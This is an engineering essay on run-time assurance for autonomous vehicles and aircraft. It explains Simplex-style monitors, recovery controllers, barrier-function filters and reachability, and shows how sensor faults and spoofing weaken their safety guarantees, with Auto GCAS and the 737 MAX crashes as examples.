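# Run-time assurance when sensors may be spoofed: monitors, recovery controllers and the reliability of perception

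## How a monitor and a recovery controller bound an autonomous system

Run-time assurance uses a small, trusted mechanism to override a capable but unverified controller in time to keep a vehicle or machine safe. Engineers have applied it to fighter aircraft, drones, cars, spacecraft and walking robots. The unverified main controller, which the standards body ASTM calls the complex function, may be a neural network, an optimisation routine, third-party software or a human pilot. A monitor uses sensor data to determine whether the main controller may stay in control. If not, a recovery controller takes over and performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked beforehand, such as braking to a stop, pulling up away from the ground or flying circles in clear air.

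### Why engineers verify the monitor instead

Regulators want evidence of safety before anyone uses a machine that can kill people when it fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains that commercial aviation rules demand strict proof of safety against any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so flight testing alone cannot supply the proof, and engineers have to reason about the design itself.

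Designers can verify a simple control law, but they mostly cannot yet verify a large neural network. Hobbs and colleagues note efforts to verify learned controllers, but find that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee. Designers also have to verify a controller again whenever they update it.

Robots built from other people's components have the same problem. In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a drone repeatedly visit four points using the low-level controller of PX4, a third-party autopilot. At high speed the drone overshot, and some of its paths ran into obstacles. A second controller, which the researchers had built from data, flew a figure of eight well on most laps but strayed dangerously on a few. Banning such controllers would prevent these brief failures, but it would also give up a lot of good flying.

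In the 1990s, Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and others at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which keeps a system safe without requiring its main controller to be verified (Seto et al., 1998; Sha, 2001). Engineers verify only the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller. These parts have to keep the system out of harm but don't have to fly well or save fuel, so they can be simple enough to verify. The proof holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers can install a new version of that controller without repeating the proof.

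Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should supplement, not replace, engineers' existing confidence in the main controller. They also warn that it adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more ways to get in. They advise using a simple controller alone where it can do the whole job.

### Three nested sets

Control engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. The safe set contains every state that is not itself harmful. Formally, it is the set of states $x$ for which every $\varphi_i(x) \ge 0$, where each function $\varphi_i$ expresses one safety requirement. For two aircraft in formation, one $\varphi_i$ might be the distance between them minus 30 metres.

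A system can satisfy every safety requirement and still be unable to avoid violating one later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has hit nothing, so it is still in the safe set, which contains every state that satisfies the requirements, but braking can't prevent a crash. Run-time assurance therefore needs a smaller set, the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the recovery controller can keep the system out of harm from then on. (Hobbs and colleagues call this smaller set the "safe set" and the larger one the "constraint set".) The whole safety argument depends on the recoverable set being forward invariant, which means that a system that starts inside it and follows the recovery controller never leaves it.

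The trigger set, the states in which the monitor does not intervene, must lie inside the recoverable set with a margin, because sensing, computing and moving the brakes or control surfaces all take time. A monitor that acted only at the edge of the safe set would act at the moment of impact. Looking one step ahead is hardly better. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that physical systems have inertia, so by the time the next state is unsafe it may be too late to recover.

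A car approaching a wall shows the sizes involved. Suppose that its sensors are accurate, that it travels at $v = 20$ m/s (72 km/h), that $\tau = 0.3$ s passes between the trigger and the first bite of the brakes, and that the brakes then slow it at $b = 6$ m/s². If it holds its speed during the delay, the distance it needs is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 6 + 33.3 = 39.3 \text{ m}.$$

If the monitor triggers 45 m from the wall, the car stops 5.7 m short of it. If the monitor triggers at 39 m, a third of a metre too late, the car hits the wall at 2 m/s. Triggering at 20 m raises the impact speed to about 15 m/s.

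The 5.7 m margin has to cover whatever the calculation left out. If the monitor samples ten times a second, the car can travel 2 m past the 45 m line before the monitor reacts, and a wet road would use up more of the margin. A single trigger distance also doesn't work for all speeds. Above about 21.5 m/s, a trigger at 45 m comes too late, and at 30 m/s the car needs 84 m. The boundary of the trigger set is therefore a curve in distance and speed, and the monitor needs accurate values of both.

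### Switching to the recovery controller

In the original form of run-time assurance, either the main controller or the recovery controller controls the vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues write the decision as a short loop. At each time step, the monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that the main controller's command would produce. If that state lies in the recoverable set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, it sends the recovery controller's command. The proof that the system stays in the recoverable set is by induction. The system starts in the set, an approved command keeps it there because the monitor has checked the next state, and a recovery command keeps it there because the set is forward invariant under the recovery controller.

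Engineers can calculate the set of recoverable states beforehand and store it as a formula, so the monitor's check at run time takes very little computation. For systems with many state variables, this calculation may be infeasible, and the methods that do scale tend to return a set much smaller than the true one, so the vehicle has to give up some safe manoeuvres. Alternatively, the monitor can repeatedly simulate the recovery manoeuvre on board. It runs the model forward for some seconds under the recovery controller and checks that the predicted path stays in the safe set and ends in a state the vehicle can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft. Simulation handles complicated vehicles and changing surroundings better, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

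If the main controller resumes control as soon as the danger condition clears, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out actuators and alarms passengers. Desai and colleagues return control only once the vehicle is well inside the safe region. Other designs keep the recovery controller active until the manoeuvre is complete or a person resets the system.

Mehmood and colleagues went further and designed a system whose recovery controller does not need to be verified. The recovery controller proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the monitor accepts the sequence only after checking that it keeps the vehicle safe permanently. If a new proposal fails the check, or the check runs out of time, the vehicle continues with the last accepted sequence. They prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided that it starts with one permanently safe sequence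 and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them without the checks, but the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart with the checks in place. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the monitor being correct and its model of the aircraft being accurate.

### Filtering the command

Switching is abrupt. A safety filter avoids this by altering an unsafe command as little as it can, so that the main controller keeps most of its authority even near the boundary. The usual tool is the control barrier function. Take a system whose state changes according to

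$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ the command, $f(x)$ the motion that happens with a command of zero, and $g(x)$ the effect of the command on the motion. Now choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter admits only commands that satisfy

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

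$L_f h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes because of $f$, and $L_g h\,u$ is the rate at which it changes because of the command, so their sum is the total rate of change of $h$. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing and zero at zero, so the condition lets $h$ fall quickly far from the edge, where $h$ is large, only slowly close to the edge, and not at all on it. A system that starts inside therefore stays inside.

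Many commands may pass this test. The filter picks the one nearest to what the main controller wanted:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the condition above.}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the main controller's command, $U$ is the set of commands the actuators can deliver, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches them. If $u_{\text{des}}$ already meets the condition, it reaches the actuators unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably.

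The car makes this concrete. Leave out the 0.3 s delay, let $d$ be the distance to the wall, and set $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, the distance left over after a full stop. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the condition becomes a ceiling on acceleration:

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 20 m/s, the main controller may still accelerate at up to 2 m/s² when the car is 60 m from the wall, but at 45 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At 33.3 m, where $h$ reaches zero, it must brake at the full 6 m/s². A switching monitor would have intervened later and then braked as hard as it could.

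The filter needs a good $h$. The distance to the wall does not work, because its rate of change depends on the car's speed and not directly on its acceleration. $L_g h$ is therefore zero, and the filter cannot help satisfy the condition by changing the command. An $h$ that overstates what the brakes can do is worse, because the car will reach a state in which no available command satisfies the condition. Hobbs and colleagues call finding a large enough recoverable set the key challenge of the method.

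When the search succeeds, the filter works even on code that nobody has inspected. At the Robotarium, a laboratory that lets people anywhere run programs on its small wheeled robots, a barrier-function filter prevents collisions and otherwise does not interfere with the programs. The basic filter assumes the state is known exactly, but later versions tolerate a bounded error.

### The value function

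Reachability analysis gives a systematic way of finding the recoverable set. It starts from a function $\ell(x)$ that measures how far a state is from harm, positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The value function is then

$$V(x) = \max_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(x(t)),$$

where $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$ for a system that starts at $x$, and $u(\cdot)$ is a whole plan of commands over time. The minimum picks out the worst moment of a plan, and the maximum picks the plan whose worst moment is least bad. If $V(x) \ge 0$, some plan keeps the system out of harm for ever. If $V(x) < 0$, none does. The states with $V \ge 0$ make up the largest recoverable set that any recovery controller could achieve, and a particular controller may achieve less.

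For the car, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall, and $V$ is the gap that remains after the hardest possible braking. With the delay restored, $V$ at 45 m and 20 m/s is 5.7 m, as before. A filter built on $V$ lets the main controller act while $V$ stays above a chosen margin. When $V$ falls to the margin, the filter applies the command that best keeps it from falling further.

Few systems are simple enough for anyone to write $V$ down by hand. A computer can build it up step by step. Let $F(x,u)$ be the state one time step after $x$ under command $u$, start with $V_0 = \ell$, and repeat

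$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\{\ell(x),\; \max_u V_k(F(x,u))\}$$

until the values settle. $V_k$ is the value for someone who looks only $k$ steps ahead. To allow for wind or an opponent, one takes the worst case over their actions inside the maximum. In continuous time the recursion turns into a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and Hobbs and colleagues list numerical solutions of that equation among the standard ways to find recoverable sets. The cost is severe. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for a car with a position and a speed, and a trillion for a vehicle with six state variables. This is a large part of the reason why an aircraft computer might simulate one escape manoeuvre instead.

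### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The best-known run-time assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the U.S. Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. The pilot is the main controller. The system is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, before the system arrived, such accidents had destroyed 87 F-16s and killed 69 people since 1979.

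*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes a system that uses the aircraft's position and velocity to continually predict the path it would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system compares the predicted path with a stored digital map of terrain heights, plus a buffer. The pilot flies until the path enters the buffer, when the system takes over and performs the recovery. It returns control as soon as the ground ahead is no longer a threat. A single fixed manoeuvre is easy to verify in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training. Designs for less agile aircraft choose among three or more manoeuvres.

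The developers decided how late the system should act by measuring the time left before a recovery must start, which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. From their choices, the developers set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have acted before the time left fell below that, so a recovery that starts later does not interfere with the pilot.

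The requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Engineers use "availability" to mean the freedom that a monitor leaves the main controller. Too little availability here could also have meant losing the protection, since one pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots can therefore interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

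In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled it level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The most recent dated official count is from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, most often after the pilot had become disoriented, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). An undated and probably earlier tally in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. The system went onto the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Navy is to begin installing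 it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

The record of saves is strong evidence that the architecture works, but somewhat weaker evidence about how often it fails, because it leaves out any crash that the system missed. Air Combat Command also reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real use, they rule out a failure rate above roughly one in 560 at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is very good for a last resort but far above one in a billion. The saves also involved human pilots, most of whom had stopped flying the aircraft properly. They do not test the system against a learned controller, which may reach unusual states for different reasons, although the monitor's logic does not depend on whether a pilot or a learned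 controller is flying.

Auto GCAS does depend on the data it receives. Hobbs and colleagues mention that the designers had to exclude a hazard in which a failure of the inertial navigation system, the unit that senses the aircraft's motion and attitude, could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks the subsystems that feed it and blocks the automatic recovery if it finds that one has failed.

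### Faults, attacks, spoofing and jamming

A failed navigation unit is one case of sensor corruption, which is any difference between a sensor's reading and the true value beyond the sensor's specified noise. A fault is an unintended breakdown or defect, such as a blocked air-speed probe or a drifting gyroscope. An attack is a deliberate act by someone who wants the system to misbehave and can choose the error and its timing. Spoofing is an attack that feeds a sensor a false signal, which the sensor accepts as genuine. A spoofed satellite navigation receiver, for example, can report a position miles from the true one. Jamming drowns the real signal in noise, so the receiver gets no usable measurement.

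## The safety argument and what it assumes about sensor data

Every proof in run-time assurance is about the vehicle's state, but the monitor has only an estimate of that state, calculated from sensor data. Faults, spoofing and jamming corrupt or remove that data. The damage they can do depends on where the safety argument uses the estimate, so this section gives the argument in full.

### Six premises

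If the following six premises hold, the vehicle stays safe whatever the main controller does. The brackets mark where each premise depends on sensor data.

1. The estimated state is true, or is wrong by no more than a known amount. (Rests on sensor data entirely.)
2. The vehicle moves as the monitor's model predicts. (Rests on sensor data where the model uses measured quantities, such as wind, weight or the grip of the road.)
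3. The trigger set lies inside the recoverable set, with enough margin for errors and delays. (Rests on sensor data only if the monitor recalculates the sets during operation.)
4. The recovery controller keeps the vehicle out of harm from every state in the recoverable set. (Rests on sensor data, unless the recovery needs no measurements.)
5. The switch to the recovery controller happens quickly enough. (Rests on sensor data in part, because late data delays the switch.)
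6. The safe set excludes every harmful state. (Rests on sensor data wherever the vehicle has to sense terrain, obstacles or other vehicles.)

Much of this fits into one line of mathematics. Let $S$, $R$ and $T$ be the safe, recoverable and trigger sets, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest possible error in the estimated state, and let $\tau$ be the longest time that can pass between the monitor's last "all clear" and the recovery controller's first effect. The guarantee needs

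$$\mathrm{Reach}_\tau(T \oplus B_\varepsilon) \subseteq R \subseteq S.$$

The set $T \oplus B_\varepsilon$ contains every state within $\varepsilon$ of a state in $T$, so it covers every true state the vehicle could be in when its estimated state is in $T$. $\mathrm{Reach}_\tau$ adds every state the main controller could drive the vehicle to in time $\tau$. If all of these states are recoverable, the recovery controller takes over in time. Checking this condition requires a value for $\varepsilon$.

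Engineers can prove on paper that one set lies inside another, but they can't prove that a model of motion matches a real machine. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a monitor that kept its system safe in simulation. Physical trials revealed dynamics the model had left out, so the researchers had to add safety margins by changing how far ahead the monitor predicts.

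The recovery controller needs measurements too. Auto GCAS can't roll an F-16 level without data on which way is up, so a failed navigation unit is dangerous. Full braking in a straight line needs far less data, which is a good reason to prefer simple recoveries.

What the monitor counts as harm can also depend on sensor data. Auto GCAS reads the terrain from a stored map, but it looks up the map at the aircraft's estimated position, so a position error gives it the wrong terrain. A car has no stored map of parked lorries and pedestrians, so it has to detect them. If it misses one, the monitor will keep the car within the wrong safe set, even if it knows the car's speed and position perfectly.

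Some proofs allow for imperfect sensors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) starts from a theorem that the system stays inside a proven set of states if the fallback control corrects each violation the monitor finds. It then extends the monitor's conditions to cover disturbed actuators and uncertain sensors. The proof still needs a weaker form of the first premise, which is that the model includes the sensors' uncertainty.

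### A range sensor that reads 10 m too long

The braking car from the previous section shows what happens when the first premise fails. With an accurate sensor, the monitor triggers at 45 m and the car needs 39.3 m to stop, which leaves a margin of 5.7 m.

Now suppose that the range sensor reads 10 m too long. When it shows 45 m, the wall is really 35 m away. The car covers 6 m before the brakes bite and has 29 m left. Braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s², it reaches the wall at

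$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 6 \cdot 29} = \sqrt{52} \approx 7.2 \text{ m/s},$$

or about 26 km/h. The monitor, the switch and the recovery controller have all worked exactly as their designers proved they would.

| Error in the range reading | True distance at the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m too short | 55 m | Stops 15.7 m from the wall |
| None | 45 m | Stops 5.7 m from the wall |
| 4 m too long | 41 m | Stops 1.7 m from the wall |
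| 10 m too long | 35 m | Hits the wall at 7.2 m/s |
| 20 m too long | 25 m | Hits the wall at 13.1 m/s |
| 39 m too long or more | 6 m or less | Hits the wall at 20 m/s |

Errors smaller than the margin do no harm. For larger errors, the impact speed is $\sqrt{2b(e-m)}$, where $b$ is the braking rate, $e$ the error and $m$ the margin, until the error is so large that the brakes do not take effect before impact. The impact speed rises most steeply just beyond the margin, reaching 3.5 m/s when the error exceeds the margin by one metre, so a system with this kind of margin gives little warning before it fails.

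An error in measured speed can also cause a collision, even when the range is exact. Suppose the monitor calculates its trigger distance from the measured speed and keeps the same 5.7 m margin. If the speed sensor reads 18 m/s when the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the monitor does not trigger until the wall is 38.1 m away, and the car hits it at about 3.9 m/s.

Engineers can allow for a large sensor error if they know its maximum size. For example, if the range sensor never reads more than 10 m too long, they can move the trigger to a reading of 49.3 m, plus the allowance for sampling. The car will then always stop in time, though it will brake earlier than necessary whenever the sensor is accurate. The accuracy figure on a sensor's data sheet describes a working sensor that receives genuine signals, so it gives no bound on what an attacker can make the sensor report.

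### How ASTM F3269 handles inputs

Aviation has a standard for run-time assurance architecture, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), which ASTM lists as the active edition. The committee wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, though it may also apply to parts of crewed ones. NASA has also published guidelines, according to Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo.

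An input manager sits between the sensors and the trusted components. It takes in both assured and unassured data, checks them, and passes on only assured data. The monitor and the recovery controller receive their data from the input manager, and the recovery controller may not accept data from any other source.

ASTM calls something "assured" when "sufficient evidence exists to demonstrate that an acceptable level of rigor has been met". For a sensor, that evidence is mostly about how engineers designed, built and tested it. Data from a satellite navigation receiver with an excellent development record therefore counts as assured even while someone is spoofing the receiver.

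The input manager performs two kinds of check. The first, data conditioning, applies to all unassured data. It drops invalid values, forces out-of-range values into the permitted range or flags them, and catches entries that are not numbers or that break the communication protocol. The second, dynamic consistency checking, applies to all data, assured or not. ASTM defines it as comparing independently measured variables using known models of behaviour. For example, if the data show an aircraft climbing steadily, the measured air pressure should be falling.

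That definition is stronger than the examples that follow it in the text, which include checking that a magnetometer heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and checking for damaged message frames, wrong parity and late messages. These checks catch broken electronics and faulty wiring, but they provide almost no evidence that a plausible reading is true. ASTM also permits voting among redundant sensors, combining several poor sensors into a better estimate, and comparing measurements with values that the input manager has estimated from other data. A designer who uses these options gets much more protection than one who only copies the examples.

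The input manager must also attach quality figures, such as accuracy, precision, update rate and latency, to everything it passes on. These figures could supply the known error on which the first premise depends. The designer has to measure and deal with every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery.

### Assurance levels and coverage

Civil aviation grades functions from level A, for those whose failure would be most serious, down to level E, and the grade sets how rigorous the development process must be. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues described the standard in *ASTM F3269* while it was still a draft. They wrote that if the complex function's job calls for level A, every component that bounds it needs level A as well. The published text is looser and leaves the level to a safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

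In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examined what current practice requires when a level A monitor is used with a complex function that is learned. The learned function must meet at least level C, the monitor must correctly detect all of that function's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and no failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail. They thought engineers could meet the last requirement through independence and isolation, but found it unclear whether the other two could be met.

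They also warn against saving effort by feeding the monitor from the software that usually cleans up a learned function's inputs. The monitor then depends on code with a lower assurance level than its own, so engineers must either raise the level of that code, which is expensive, or stop claiming that the monitor is the more trustworthy part.

As described, the pattern's run-time monitors receive "trusted inputs", but a monitor's assurance level doesn't make its inputs true. A level A monitor will very reliably compare a reading of 45 m with a threshold of 45 m, but it will also reliably reach the wrong answer if the reading is wrong.

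Coverage is the other half of the standard's argument. Let $D_{RF_i}$ be the set of operating points at which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the set at which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour. The system's coverage is

$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big).$$

At every point in the coverage set, at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. The designer must calculate this set and make sure that the aircraft uses the system only inside it. Nagarajan and colleagues add that designers should close any gap with a new monitor or recovery function, or forbid operation there.

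Designers choose the dimensions of the coverage. Nagarajan and colleagues give speed, control authority, field of view and sensor range as examples. A designer could add "the satellite signal is genuine" as another dimension, but the aircraft would then need a way to verify the signal before it could determine whether it was inside the coverage. Even with the usual dimensions, an aircraft with a false airspeed reading may leave the coverage without any onboard system detecting it.

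### What the checks cannot show

An input manager would not catch the error in the earlier example of the car whose range sensor reads 10 m too long. The reading of 45 m is within the sensor's range, arrives on time and is in the right format. It falls by 2 m every tenth of a second, as it should at 20 m/s, so it agrees with the speed sensor. A constant offset does not change how fast the reading falls, so comparing that rate with the speed will never reveal the error. Only another measurement of the distance could expose it.

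A sudden offset would show up as a jump, but an attacker can avoid this by building the error slowly. To add 10 m over 10 seconds, the attacker only has to make the wall seem to approach at 19 m/s instead of 20, and the consistency check would need a tolerance below 5 per cent to detect the difference. Designers cannot tighten the tolerance indefinitely, because sensors disagree slightly even without spoofing, and each false alarm takes control away from the main controller.

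Jamming is easier to detect than spoofing because even the most basic check catches a missing measurement. The monitor can then trigger a recovery, provided that the recovery does not need the missing data.

Cryptography can prove that a message came from a particular sensor and that nobody altered it on the way, but it cannot prove that the sensor measured the world correctly. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) makes this point about mobile phone networks, where software adjusts the network using phones' reports about their signal. An attacker who owns some of the phones can have them create a load on purpose and then report it truthfully. The reports pass every cryptographic check because they are not forged.

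Al-Eryani argues that run-time assurance still contains the attack in that case, because the network has actually moved towards danger and the monitor can detect the movement. An attacker who writes false values into some of the channels is far more dangerous, and Al-Eryani proves under what conditions this defeats every possible monitor that reads those channels.

Sensor data limits how accurately a monitor can assess risk, and better monitoring software won't remove that limit. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines an ideal monitor as a standard for judging the risk assessments of real ones. Even the ideal monitor can assess the risk wrongly, because its observations may not match what the system is doing.

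ASTM's requirements do not mention attacks or spoofing, and "security" appears only in the list of keywords. A careful designer could still use sensors that are hard to fool, but a careless one could meet the requirements with a single satellite receiver and a range check.

### Random failures have a rate

Safety engineers can accept imperfect monitors as long as the failures are random. Suppose a car's monitor has to intervene once in 1,000 hours, and the range sensor dangerously overestimates the distance on one in 100,000 of those occasions. The protection then fails once in 100 million hours. Adding a second range sensor that is equally reliable and fails independently would reduce the failure rate to once in 10 trillion hours.

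Sylvester Kaczmarek applied this kind of reasoning to run-time assurance in a 2026 article in *Neurocomputing*. As Al-Eryani describes it, Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor with three measured properties: how often it misses a danger, how long it takes to detect one, and how often it raises a false alarm. He uses these to derive an upper bound on the risk of failure over a limited period. Al-Eryani calls this the strongest existing statement of the guarantee for an imperfect monitor.

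*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) has a theorem of the same family, for a controller that plans ahead and always keeps a safe fallback plan ready. It puts the probability that the system stays safe up to a time limit at no less than

$$1 - \delta - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| + 1} - \mathrm{TV}(P, P').$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate of missed faults the designer will accept, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of recorded examples used to calibrate the monitor. The last term, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions of faults differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. With $\delta = 0.05$, 99 examples and identical distributions, the system stays safe with probability at least 94 per cent.

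An attacker makes the calculation uninformative through its last term. He doesn't draw errors from the recorded faults, and he has every reason to choose one that resembles none of them. The distance then approaches 1 and the bound falls below zero, so the theorem remains true but provides no guarantee.

The simple calculation for the car fails in the same way because, as Al-Eryani notes, adversarial errors don't have a rate as random errors do. An attacker corrupts the sensor on the approach he cares about, not on a random one in 100,000, so a car under attack loses its protection every time it needs it. Multiplying the two sensors' failure rates also assumed that they fail independently, so the second sensor helps only if the attacker can't corrupt both.

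Al-Eryani also claims that every statement of the guarantee he knows of assumes the error is either zero or random. This is slightly overstated, since one can instead assume that the error stays within a fixed limit, without using probabilities. That assumption covers an attacker who cannot push the error past the limit. The difficulty is then justifying the limit.

Testing does not provide the missing rate. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* reports that a related system completed 92 per cent of its missions under a mixture of adversarial and environmental faults. That figure applies only to the attacks in the mixture. An attacker who studied the system would concentrate on the attacks behind the other 8 per cent, or look for new ones.

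Long operation without failure is weak evidence of safety even when there is no attacker. Rushby notes in *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems* that after 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 failure-free hours is only about even. That estimate assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and a spoofing attack would break that assumption. Years of flight without spoofing are therefore no evidence of how a fleet would perform under attack.

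### Separate standards for safety and security

Civil aviation standards address failures and attacks separately. A safety assessment under the guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761 sets a tolerable failure rate per flight hour and an assurance level, and DO-178C and DO-254 govern how engineers develop software and hardware to that level. DO-326A covers deliberate electronic interference and sets out a security process for airworthiness. Fenn and colleagues make the same division, examining architectures for safety and suggesting that others could extend the approach to security.

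Road vehicles have three main standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks.

Spoofing a range sensor does not fit neatly under either safety or security. The sensor has not malfunctioned, since it correctly measures the signal that reaches it, and the design may be adequate for genuine signals. The attacker may never have touched the car's computers or networks, where security engineers have traditionally looked first. Someone still has to decide whether a spoofed reading can defeat the monitor, which requires both the safety team's knowledge of the recoverable set and the security team's knowledge of the attack.

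Safety and security engineers' results are also hard to combine. Safety engineers work with failures per hour, while security engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 rate how feasible an attack is, for instance by the time, expertise and equipment it would take. A rating of "medium feasibility" is not a probability, so engineers can't multiply it by a failure rate and compare the result with a target such as one failure per billion hours.

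Part of hazard analysis applies to both faults and attacks. Fenn and colleagues describe a method in which analysts apply five prompts to each flow of data in a system: the data never arrives, arrives when it should not, arrives early, arrives late, or has the wrong value. An analyst who asks what happens when the distance to the wall is wrong by 10 m will find the same crash whether a fault or an attack caused the error, but will need another source for the likelihood of that error.

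Mobile networks have a similar gap. Al-Eryani reviewed the security work of the O-RAN Alliance, an industry body for open radio networks, and found controls that protect learned models from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. None of them checks whether an action is right for the network's actual state. An authorised program with an intact model can keep issuing harmful commands for as long as its authorisation lasts.

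### Writing the doubt into the safety case

A safety case is the structured argument a developer gives a regulator or customer to show that a system is safe enough. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates of such arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, covering autonomous systems with learned components. Each argument starts from a claim, such as "the car always stops before the wall", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Side claims justify each step, for example by explaining why the smaller claims together are enough to support the larger one.

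The templates also require the writer to record "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater gives reason to believe the claim is false, such as a test in which the car hit the wall. An undercutting defeater gives reason to stop trusting the support for the claim. Sensor spoofing is an undercutting defeater. It means that a thousand successful braking tests no longer support the claim if they all used unspoofed range data, though it doesn't show that the car will crash.

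Writing down a defeater does not remove it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that expressing doubts as a numerical level of confidence is still a research topic, and that in many cases assessors will decide by discussion whether a doubt still matters. Discussion works tolerably well for doubts about test coverage, but two competent assessors could easily disagree about an attacker of unknown skill and motive.

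Some of the same premises are named in other guidance. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a switching architecture does not by itself show that the main and backup channels are independent. It says the safety case must cover whether the channels share sensors, power, processors or timing, and must include evidence that the monitor detects hazards early enough and that the fallback can keep the system within the safe set. Paul, Prince and colleagues built premise-based arguments of this kind for the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using a learned system that aligns an aircraft with a runway.

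The most important question under attack is whether the main controller and the monitor share sensors. If both read the same range sensor, one false reading causes the controller to keep driving and the monitor to allow it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner show how much harm a protective function can do when it acts on one false reading. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down in manual flight when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

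On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Its left sensor had shown about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15.

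Both were faults rather than attacks. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as regulators required. It resembled a run-time assurance system in that it was a simple automatic function that overrode the pilots based on its own sensor data. It was not a full run-time assurance system, because it had no separate monitor to check its input and there was no proof that its action was safe from every state in which it might act.

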